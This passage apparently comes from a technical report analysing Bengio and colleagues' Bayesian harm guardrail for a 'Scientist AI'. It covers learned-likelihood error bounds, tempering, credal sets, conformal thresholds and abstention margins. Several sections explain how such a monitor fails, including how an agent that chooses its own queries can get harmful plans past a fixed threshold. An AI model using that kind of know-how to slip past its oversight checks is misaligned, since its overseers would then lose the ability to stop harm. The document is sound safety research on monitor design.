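learned posterior of T = exact posterior of T × exp(e_T) / Σᵢ P(i | data) exp(eᵢ)

If every error lies between −B and B, the numerator is at least exp(−B) and the sum is at most exp(B). Combining this with the limit on the exact posterior gives, with probability at least 1 − d and at every moment,

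learned posterior of T ≥ exp(−2B) × d × P(T)

A guardrail that uses the learned posterior therefore keeps the true theory in its set if α is below exp(−2B) × d × P(T). If the error is at most e nats per observation, the accumulation formula gives B = ne in the worst case after n observations. The table assumes e = 0.01, a prior of 0.001 and d = 0.05.

| Observations | B (nats) | Cutoff | Samples needed to find the theory |
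|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.00005 | 60,000 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0000068 | 440,000 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.00000092 | 3.3 million |
| 500 | 5 | 0.0000000023 | 1.3 billion |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.0000000000001 | 29 trillion |

If a designer kept the original cutoff of 0.00005, the guaranteed confidence would fall from 95 per cent to 63 per cent after 100 observations and to zero after 150.

The network also estimates h for each theory, and an error there comes on top. If no estimate is too low by more than ε, then

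h(T) ≤ highest learned estimate in the set + ε

Only an underestimate of harm under the true theory does damage, but ε has to cover every theory because nobody knows which one is true. Even a small ε can make a guardrail against rare harms block everything, as happens when ε is 2 percentage points and the guardrail blocks anything above 1 per cent. A bound on the error in log-odds is less restrictive, since an estimate of 1 per cent with a possible error of one nat gives an upper limit of 2.7 per cent. Errors in scoring the records and errors in predicting harm are probably related, because a network that misapplies "toxic" in the first task will misapply it in the second.

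These are worst cases. If the errors were independent across observations and averaged zero, the log-odds between T and a single rival would typically be off by 0.45 nats after 1,000 observations. Lowering the cutoff to about 40 per cent of its exact value would then offset the error 97.5 per cent of the time at any one moment. Designers would need evidence of independence before relying on this, and the shared errors in current language models are evidence against it. Tempering the likelihood would also shrink the exponent, but it would weaken the evidence.

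In another respect, the worst case is too optimistic, because no single B can cover an unlimited number of theories. The learned posterior depends instead on the average of exp(eᵢ) weighted by the exact posterior. Suppose a theory has an exact posterior of one in a billion and the network overrates it by 30 nats. It adds about 10,700 to this average, so the learned posterior of the true theory falls by roughly that factor. A search for high-scoring theories tends to find such errors.

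### Finding theories that are almost never sampled

A guardrail can't take the highest h over theories it hasn't found. If it samples theories from the posterior, the chance that k samples all miss a theory with posterior p is about exp(−pk). This falls to 5 per cent when k is about 3/p, which gives the last column of the table. At the cutoff for 100 observations, the guardrail needs about 440,000 samples. At 1,000 samples a second, this would take seven minutes, while the cutoff for 1,000 observations would take about 920 years. The guardrail can reuse the samples until the data change, but it needs a new estimate of harm from every sampled theory for each action the agent proposes.

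A directed search would need far fewer draws. In his 2024 post, Bengio suggested drawing theories on the assumption that the action causes harm, which makes the chance of drawing a theory proportional to its posterior times h. Suppose the rare theory has a posterior of 0.0000068 and gives harm a probability of 50 per cent, while all the others give it 0.01 per cent. The rare theory then makes up 3.3 per cent of the draws, and about 90 draws are enough instead of 440,000. At the cutoff for 1,000 observations, the directed search still needs about 6 billion.

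This saving depends on the network's estimates of h. If the network estimated the harm under the rare theory at 0.01 per cent as well, the search would not favour that theory, and finding it would not raise the alarm anyway.

Sampling also can't reveal the missing theories that worried Bengio most, because a network won't generate a theory that it wrongly treats as implausible. He proposed drawing some theories from a separate, more exploratory generator and making sure that the system considers every theory in the scientific literature. The system should then predict harm whenever any plausible human theory does, and miss only theories that people have also missed. With a learned likelihood, this works only if the network also scores those theories well enough to keep them in the credible set.

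### When no theory is correct

Every result so far assumes realizability. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* treats this as the main weakness of the 2024 paper. According to the critical note, if the true theory is missing from those the system considers, the bound gives no information and has no approximate version to fall back on. The note also argues that checking the assumption is circular, because knowing that the system considers a correct theory of the world would require checking its model of the world, and a working guarantee was supposed to make that check unnecessary.

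In 2026, Bengio and colleagues made realizability an explicit requirement. They support it by allowing theories of any length in ordinary language, mathematics or code, which should be able to express every known scientific model. The class is also countable, as the 2024 proofs require, because all finite texts can be listed in order. The circularity objection is therefore less damaging than it looks when applied to whether the true theory is in the class, but it still applies to how much prior probability that theory gets. Under a prior of 2 to the power of −L, where L is a theory's length in bits, a theory of only ten bits has a prior of about 0.001. A theory that takes 1,000 bits to state needs a cutoff of about 5 × 10⁻³⁰³, even with an exact likelihood. A designer who picks a practical cutoff is in effect assuming that the true theory is short, and has no way to check this.

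Bengio noted that a known theory can be much shorter if the system cites it, as a scientist cites a paper. Picking one entry from a billion takes about 30 bits, which gives a cutoff of about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ and about 64 billion samples. But a citation contains almost nothing that a computer could run to get a likelihood. The network must have learned what the cited theory implies, so shortening theories this way makes the system rely more on the learned likelihood.

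The note's claim that no fallback exists is too strong, because with independent data the posterior still settles on the closest theories, as Bengio and colleagues remark. But the guardrail then limits the harm those theories predict instead of the true harm. Suppose the solvent injures 1 per cent of its users, and the only theories put the rate at 0.01 per cent and 10 per cent. The first is 0.036 nats per use from the truth and the second 0.071, so the posterior settles on the first. If the two start with equal probability and the cutoff is 0.00005, the 10 per cent theory drops out of the credible set after about 280 uses. From then on, the guardrail's risk estimate is a hundredth of the true value, and more data only increase the posterior's confidence in the wrong theory.

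The posterior may also fail to settle on any one theory. In an example from the appendix, a coin is fair, but the only theories with a prior above zero are equally wrong in opposite directions. If one gives heads a probability of 80 per cent and the other 20 per cent, each flip moves the log-odds between them by 1.39 nats one way or the other. The log-odds therefore wander without limit, and the theory with the higher posterior keeps changing. If heads is the harmful outcome, then after 100 flips there is about a 24 per cent chance that the 80 per cent theory has dropped out of a credible set with a cutoff of 0.00005. The guardrail would then put the probability of harm at 20 per cent when it is actually 50 per cent.

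We can say more when the class contains a good approximation. This is again this report's own derivation, with an exact likelihood. Suppose T is missing, but a theory A in the class has a log-likelihood within L nats of T's on the data so far. The ratio of the class's average probability for the data to T's probability is a supermartingale that starts at one, so Ville's inequality applies to it too. With probability at least 1 − d,

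P(A | data) ≥ exp(−L) × d × P(A)

The approximate theory therefore stays in the set if the designer multiplies the cutoff by exp(−L). A theory that puts the injury rate at 1.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent loses about 0.00005 nats per use, or half a nat after 10,000 uses, so the cutoff must fall by about 40 per cent. The guarantee weakens gradually as the approximation gets worse, but it bounds only the probability of harm that A predicts. Because L grows with the data, a theory that is noticeably wrong about common events will eventually drop out, even if it is right about the rare harm.

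### Six open problems

Bengio and colleagues end the 2024 paper with six open problems and suggest approaches to five of them.

| Problem | Suggested approach |
|---|---|
| Limiting over-caution | Let the agent learn from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour |
| Estimating posteriors efficiently | Train a network to do the inference in advance, with help from Monte Carlo sampling |
| Finding a cautious theory quickly | Sample at a low temperature, which concentrates the search on the highest scores |
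| Theories too large to state in full | Find bounds that need only partial explanations, such as stories about what could go wrong |
| Defining harm in ordinary language | Learn a range of formal interpretations and how probable each one is |
| Errors in the learned estimates | None |

Over-caution and errors in the learned likelihood make each other worse. Some simple theories fit all the data but predict harm from harmless actions. One example is the theory that everything works as usual except that untried actions are disastrous. If that exception takes 20 bits to state, the theory's posterior is at most about one in a million, and the exact cutoff of 0.00005 excludes it. A cutoff corrected for an error of 0.01 nats per observation includes the theory after about 200 observations. The guardrail then blocks every new action, and records of familiar actions will never rule the theory out.

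Partial explanations look more promising. Bengio and colleagues hope they would remove the need for a single correct model of everything. They might also reduce the error from the learned likelihood, because a partial theory about a solvent needs a score only for records that involve the solvent. If one record in 1,000 involves it, the bound on the total error over 100,000 records falls from 1,000 nats to 1. This would work only if the system could reliably recognize the relevant records, and a hazard often shows up first in records that nobody thought were relevant.

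In August 2024, Bengio argued in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that more computing power would also tighten the bounds. The corrected cutoff, however, improves only if computing power lowers e faster than new data raise n. Errors might also understate harm. In the seminar announcement *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*, Bengio asked whether training an estimated posterior could create loopholes with an optimistic bias about harm. Such a bias would raise ε and lower the scores of theories that predict harm. The 2026 design sets its abstention threshold conservatively to allow for estimation error, but Bengio and colleagues leave an explicit estimator of that error to future work.

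## Conservative estimates and what they cost

Statisticians often work with models they know to be slightly wrong, so they have several ways to allow for errors in a likelihood. A system can give each record less weight, use the worst case among several likelihoods, set its margins from past outcomes, or decline to answer. Each method assumes something about the error and makes the system less useful.

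### Giving each record less weight

Tempering raises the likelihood to a power w between 0 and 1, which multiplies every weight of evidence by w. With w = 0.1, the 1.39 nats from the three fish become 0.14. The network's errors shrink by the same factor.

Bengio and colleagues did not consider tempering in 2024, but their proof extends to it. For each theory i, let rᵢ be the probability it gives to all the data, divided by the probability that the true theory T gives. The tempered posterior of T is then

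P(T) / Σᵢ P(i) rᵢʷ

The curve xʷ bends downwards when w is below 1, so the average of the powers can't exceed the power of the average (Jensen's inequality):

Σᵢ P(i) rᵢʷ ≤ (Σᵢ P(i) rᵢ)ʷ

The sum in brackets is a supermartingale that starts at one, and with probability at least 1 − d it never reaches 1/d. The tempered posterior of T therefore never falls below dʷ × P(T). If the network's log-likelihoods are wrong by at most e nats per observation, each rᵢ is too large by a factor of at most exp(2ne), which tempering reduces to exp(2wne). With probability at least 1 − d,

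learned tempered posterior of T ≥ exp(−2wne) × dʷ × P(T)

This holds for every w at once, so a designer can choose the power after seeing the data. The table uses 1,000 observations, e = 0.01, a prior of 0.001 and d = 0.05. For the solvent example, the last column gives the number of records needed, with an exact likelihood, for the true theory to become as probable as a rival that started out 1,000 times as probable.

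| Power w | Correction for errors | Credible-set cutoff | Samples needed to find T | Records needed to catch the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | exp(−20) | 0.0000000000001 | 29 trillion | 190,000 |
| 0.1 | exp(−2) | 0.0001 | 30,000 | 1.9 million |
| 0.01 | exp(−0.2) | 0.0008 | 3,800 | 19 million |

Tempering makes the credible set practical again, but theories that the data should have refuted stay in the set along with the true one. Suppose a theory with a prior of 1 per cent predicts harm from half of all actions, and the exact likelihood counts against it by a factor of 100,000. Tempering with w = 0.1 reduces that factor to only 3.2. The theory keeps a posterior of about 0.3 per cent, far above the cutoff, and the guardrail keeps blocking harmless actions.

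The ratio of evidence to bias also stays the same. A million records gave 36 nats of evidence for the true theory about the solvent and 40 nats of bias towards its rival. With w = 0.1, they give 3.6 and 4. The forecast risk rises from 0.03 per cent to 0.41 per cent, so the guardrail blocks the recommendation. After ten million records, the risk is back at 0.03 per cent and the guardrail allows the recommendation.

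A power that shrinks as the data grow avoids this. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening*, start from the assumption that the records are a slightly corrupted version of data that some theory in the class really did generate. Instead of conditioning on the exact records, they condition on the event that the uncorrupted data lie close to them, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. They don't know how close, so they give the distance an exponential distribution with mean 1/m. The resulting "coarsened" posterior is approximately a tempered one with

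w = 1 / (1 + n/m)

The records then never count for more than m records' worth of evidence, because wn stays below m.

Miller and Dunson's example tests whether a coin is fair. They want to tolerate corruption that shifts the share of heads by about two percentage points, so they set m = 1,250. Suppose the coin is fair, but corrupted records show 51 per cent heads. After 100,000 flips, the ordinary posterior for a fair coin is about one in two million, while the coarsened posterior from their formula is about 96 per cent. If the records show 56 per cent heads, well outside the tolerance, the coarsened posterior falls to about 0.3 per cent. Miller and Dunson derive the formula properly only for observations with finitely many possible values, and describe its extension to other data as heuristic.

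For a learned likelihood, the cap limits the error in the log-odds to 2me nats, however many records there are. Capping the solvent data at 100,000 records would keep the forecast risk at or above about 0.41 per cent, so the guardrail would always block the recommendation. The drawback is that a coarsened posterior never becomes certain. If the solvent really injures only 0.01 per cent of its users, about 150 recorded uses would bring the excess log-odds below the threshold of 3 nats, given full weight and an exact likelihood. With the cap, the evidence for safety can't exceed 0.95 nats, the forecast risk stays at 0.29 per cent, and the guardrail permanently blocks a harmless solvent.

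The larger the error per record, the lower the cap must be. Keeping the log-odds error to 2 nats requires m = 1/e, which is 100 records when e is 0.01. In Potash's tests, current models missed the truth by roughly 0.25 nats even where their answers were coherent. An error of that size on every record would allow only four records' worth of evidence.

A cap that tight can also make the system less cautious, because a tempered posterior stays nearer the prior, which may assign harm a low probability. With m = 4, the likelihood of the three fish results is raised to the power 0.57. Even if that likelihood is exact, the posterior probability of toxicity drops from 31 per cent to 20 per cent, and the fourth fish's predicted chance of death from 38 per cent to 32 per cent. A rule against exposures with more than a one-in-three chance of death would then allow the fourth fish to be exposed. Tempering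 is conservative for a guardrail that takes the highest estimate in a credible set, but the 2026 guardrail averages over the posterior, so tempering can lower its estimate of harm.

#### Learning the power from data

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, estimate the power from the data. In their simplest experiment, a computer tosses a fair coin for each data point. On heads, it draws x at random between −1 and 1 and sets y to random noise around zero. On tails, it sets both to exactly zero. The candidate theories are polynomial curves that assume the same amount of noise everywhere, so none of them is right. A flat line at zero is the best of them by several measures, including Kullback-Leibler divergence.

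In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment, the posterior should have settled on the flat line, but as the data grew it moved towards ever more complicated curves and predicted badly. The points at exactly zero caused the trouble, although they look like the easiest to explain. When Grünwald and van Ommen changed the setup so that the noise was constant, as the model assumed, ordinary Bayesian inference did very well.

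Their remedy, SafeBayes, goes through the data in order and favours powers of the likelihood under which theories drawn from the posterior so far predict the next point well. It chose a power of about 0.4 for 100 data points of this kind. Across their experiments, it clearly outperformed ordinary Bayesian inference when all the theories were wrong, and did hardly any worse when one was right. Treating the power as another unknown with its own prior tempered the likelihood far too little.

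SafeBayes would probably miss the errors that matter most for a Scientist AI, because it selects a power well below one only when the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate. If a network interprets "toxic" as a 95 per cent death rate, the posterior concentrates quickly on the moderate theory. That theory predicts the deaths well, so SafeBayes would not reduce the power.

Another way to set the power is to use outcomes. The slopes that Igoe and colleagues fitted in biology are in effect estimates of the right power, and multiplying Qwen3's updates by its slope of 0.13 would make them the right size on average. But a single power can't correct uneven inflation. If a network weights injuries correctly but safe uses 4.7 times too heavily, the two sides still tie at any power.

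A designer could instead discount some records more than others. In the solvent example, nearly all of the bias comes from the 999 records in 1,000 that have nothing to do with solvents. If those get w = 0.1 and the rest get full weight, a million records give 36 nats of evidence against a bias of 4, so the true theory easily comes out ahead. The supermartingale argument still works one record at a time if the designer fixes each power before seeing the record. Sorting records by topic is also safe if all the theories assign each topic the same frequency. Sorting them by outcome is unsafe because a rule that gave full weight to safe uses and discounted injuries would favour the rival theory even with an exact likelihood.

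### Taking the worst of several likelihoods

A system can also keep several likelihoods and act on the one that gives the highest probability of harm. Suppose the toxicologist's colleagues use "toxic" for any death rate between 70 and 95 per cent. After the three fish, the posteriors from these readings put the probability of toxicity between 14 and 34 per cent and the fourth fish's chance of dying between 30 and 38 per cent. A guardrail that uses the highest estimate would protect the fish, even if the network gave most weight to the 95 per cent reading. Statisticians call such a collection of probability distributions a credal set.

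Suppose designers train five networks, build a credible set of theories from each, and use the highest estimate of harm under any theory in any set. That estimate is guaranteed to be at least as high as the true probability of harm if at least one network is accurate enough to keep the true theory in its set and to estimate the harm under it correctly. The designers don't need to know which network that is.

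False alarms accumulate in the same way. If each network wrongly blocks 2 per cent of harmless answers, independently of the others, five networks together block 9.6 per cent and ten block about 18 per cent.

The benefit depends on the networks making different mistakes. Suppose each of the five misses 10 per cent of hazards. If the misses are independent, all five miss one hazard in 100,000. If half of each network's misses have a cause common to all five, all five still miss about 5 per cent of hazards, so the four extra networks only halve the risk.

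Networks trained on the same text are likely to share mistakes. Different random starting weights give them different random errors, but they all fit the same regularities in the text. If people mostly write "toxic" about substances that kill nearly everything exposed to them, every network will learn to associate the word with a death rate near 95 per cent. If a source is wrong and few others contradict it, all the networks will learn its error. The models in the biology experiments shared errors in this way, and taking the worst of five estimates does not correct an error that all five share.

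Designers would have to deliberately make the members differ. They could train one network mainly on measurements and another on text, compute exact scores for the theories that can be written as programs, or list the possible readings of an important word, as in the range from 70 to 95 per cent. The last option takes little work, but it covers only the words that somebody thought to list.

A credal set can also become less informative as evidence arrives. Suppose the chance that a compound is toxic is exactly 10 per cent, and a source reports on it that is right with some fixed but unknown probability between 10 and 90 per cent. If the source reports "toxic", the probability of toxicity ranges from 1.2 per cent, for the least reliable source, to 50 per cent, for the most reliable. If it reports "harmless", the range is the same, but the least reliable source gives the 50 per cent. The guardrail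 uses the top of the range, so its estimate rises from 10 to 50 per cent whichever report it receives. Since most of the Scientist AI's records are reports by sources of uncertain quality, a worst-case system that updated in this way could block almost everything.

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, deals with this problem using sets of distributions. It compares policies in advance by their worst-case results, and each policy specifies what to do after every possible report. Ignoring the unreliable source therefore remains an option, and the estimate can stay at 10 per cent. A hypothesis in this theory may also leave questions open. For example, "At least one user in 100 is injured" can be a hypothesis that leaves the weather unspecified, and the truth only has to be consistent with it. That would weaken the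 assumption of realizability and remove the need to score unrelated records. But the theory is about agents that choose policies to maximize some value, so it might suit a guardrail, which chooses between releasing and withholding, better than a Predictor, which has to return a single probability.

### Margins set from past outcomes

Conformal prediction sets a margin from the ranks of past errors and assumes nothing about their size, direction or cause. For a guardrail, designers could collect 99 cases in which an answer led to harm and record the excess log-odds the network had estimated for each. They would then set the abstention threshold at the fifth-lowest estimate. If the next harmful case comes from the same source as the first 99, its estimate is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at most a 5 per cent chance of falling below the threshold and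 letting the answer through.

This corrects a consistent bias without anyone having to diagnose it. If the network underestimates every hazard by 3 nats, the 99 recorded estimates are also 3 nats too low, which lowers the threshold by the same amount. However, the guardrail now also withholds harmless answers with estimates in the same range.

The 5 per cent is an average over all harmful cases, so it need not hold for each kind. If solvents account for 4 per cent of the harmful cases and the network misses every one of them, the guarantee can still hold.

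Severe harms are too rare for this method. Reducing the chance of a miss to 1 in 1,000 takes at least 999 harmful cases. For a solvent that injures 1 per cent of its users, that means tracking about 100,000 users, and for one that injures 0.01 per cent, about ten million. For an event such as an AI system copying its weights to an outside server, designers would have to use simulated cases and assume that the network's errors on them resemble its errors on real ones. Calibrating against exact posteriors for theories written as programs requires a similar assumption, because the network may make different mistakes with theories in prose.

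The ranking assumes that each new case comes from the same source as the earlier ones, which is no longer true when an agent chooses the queries. If 5 per cent of harmful plans get through and the errors are independent, an agent that tries 20 harmful plans has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Some versions of the method adjust the threshold after each outcome, and can keep the long-run share of errors near its target even when an adversary picks the cases. But they tighten the threshold only after harm has occurred, so they are no use against a harm that must not happen even once. The guardrail also loses some of the evidence it needs, because withholding an answer prevents anyone from observing whether it would have done damage.

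This kind of calibration can fit the rules of the 2026 design. Bengio and colleagues list calibration on the fixed dataset among the criteria the scaffold may use, and choosing the threshold from recorded outcomes does not change the Predictor. But using what happened after release to choose among trained Predictors, or among tempering powers inside their training, would introduce the signal from consequences that the design forbids.

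### Declining to answer

The 2026 paper relies mainly on abstention. Its formal version of the claim that overconfident answers become rare is called epistemic caution. For any level ρ between 0 and 1, the Predictor fails on a query if either

Q(y | x) < ρ/2 while Pₙ(y | x) > ρ, or

Q(y | x) > 1 − ρ/2 while Pₙ(y | x) < 1 − ρ

A Predictor in training is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of queries in use that produce such failures shrinks to zero as computing power grows. This property follows from the convergence assumption, because in every failure the Predictor differs from the posterior by more than ρ/2.

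In practice, training leaves some error, and the definition then guarantees little about rare harms. If the remaining error is one percentage point, caution holds only for levels of 2 per cent or more. A network that gives the solvent a risk of 0.01 per cent when the posterior gives 1 per cent still meets the definition at all of those levels.

The paper deals with the remaining error by adding a margin to each decision. To be confident that the posterior probability of harm is below 1 per cent when the network may be off by 0.3 percentage points, we should have the guardrail require an estimate below 0.7 per cent. If the network may be off by a full percentage point, even an estimate of zero would be too high.

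The guardrail uses the excess log-odds of harm and counts a negative excess as zero. The abstention threshold in the following cases is 3 nats.

| Chance of harm if the system abstains | Chance of harm if it answers | Excess (nats) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 30 in a million | 3.4 | Withhold |
| 1% | 15% | 2.9 | Release |
| 10% | 60% | 2.6 | Release |

Log-odds make the guardrail sensitive to small risks, which suits catastrophes, but the guardrail releases an answer that makes harm six times as likely when the risk is already high. A separate limit on the probability of harm would catch the last two cases. Bengio and colleagues also clip probabilities to keep the log-odds finite. If the lower limit were 0.1 per cent, the guardrail would measure no increase from an answer that raised the chance of a catastrophe from one in a million to one in 1,000.

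Suppose the designers accept a true excess of up to 3 nats, and each of the two log-odds may be wrong by 0.25 nats. Their difference may then be wrong by 0.5 nats, so the threshold should be 2.5. That margin is tolerable, but it would not have blocked the solvent recommendation. After a million records, the learned excess for that recommendation was 1.2 nats and the exact excess was 4.6, an error of 3.4. A margin of 3.4 would put the threshold below zero. Because the computed excess is never negative, any threshold of zero or less withholds every answer.

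Lower thresholds also withhold more useful answers. Suppose harmless answers add no risk, and the network's estimates of the excess vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. A threshold of 1 nat withholds 2.3 per cent of these answers, and a threshold of 0.5 nats withholds 16 per cent.

Conservative estimates block many more harmless answers when the risk limit applies to a whole deployment. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a risk budget among the answers a system will release, provided that someone first establishes how the risks of single answers combine. If the log-odds added up, a budget of 3 nats over 10,000 answers would allow 0.0003 nats per answer. A network whose estimates vary by 0.5 nats would exceed that allowance by chance on about half of all harmless answers.

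Withholding an answer is safe only if nothing bad follows from it. A doctor who gets no answer about a drug interaction still has to decide what to prescribe. The paper assumes abstention is the conservative option, and says the threshold needs a separate analysis when abstention carries its own risk.

All of these margins depend on knowing how large the error is. Bengio and colleagues leave corrections for finite data and finite computing power outside the scope of their paper, and they leave measuring computational uncertainty to future work. They offer one way for the Predictor to represent uncertainty about its own approximation. The statement "The posterior probability of harm is below 1 per cent" is either true or false, because the prior and the data determine the posterior. The guardrail could query the Predictor for the probability that this statement is true, and abstain if that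 probability were only 70 per cent.

This should work for doubts that come from a hard calculation, such as a slow interaction between two drugs that the network could not follow to the end. It is unreliable when the network has misread a word. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for theories in prose, so there is no record of whether the statement about harm is true, and the network has to judge it with the same likelihoods that produced the first answer. A network that takes "toxic" to mean a 95 per cent death rate could be nearly certain that the posterior for toxicity after three fish is below 20 per cent, when it is 31 per cent.
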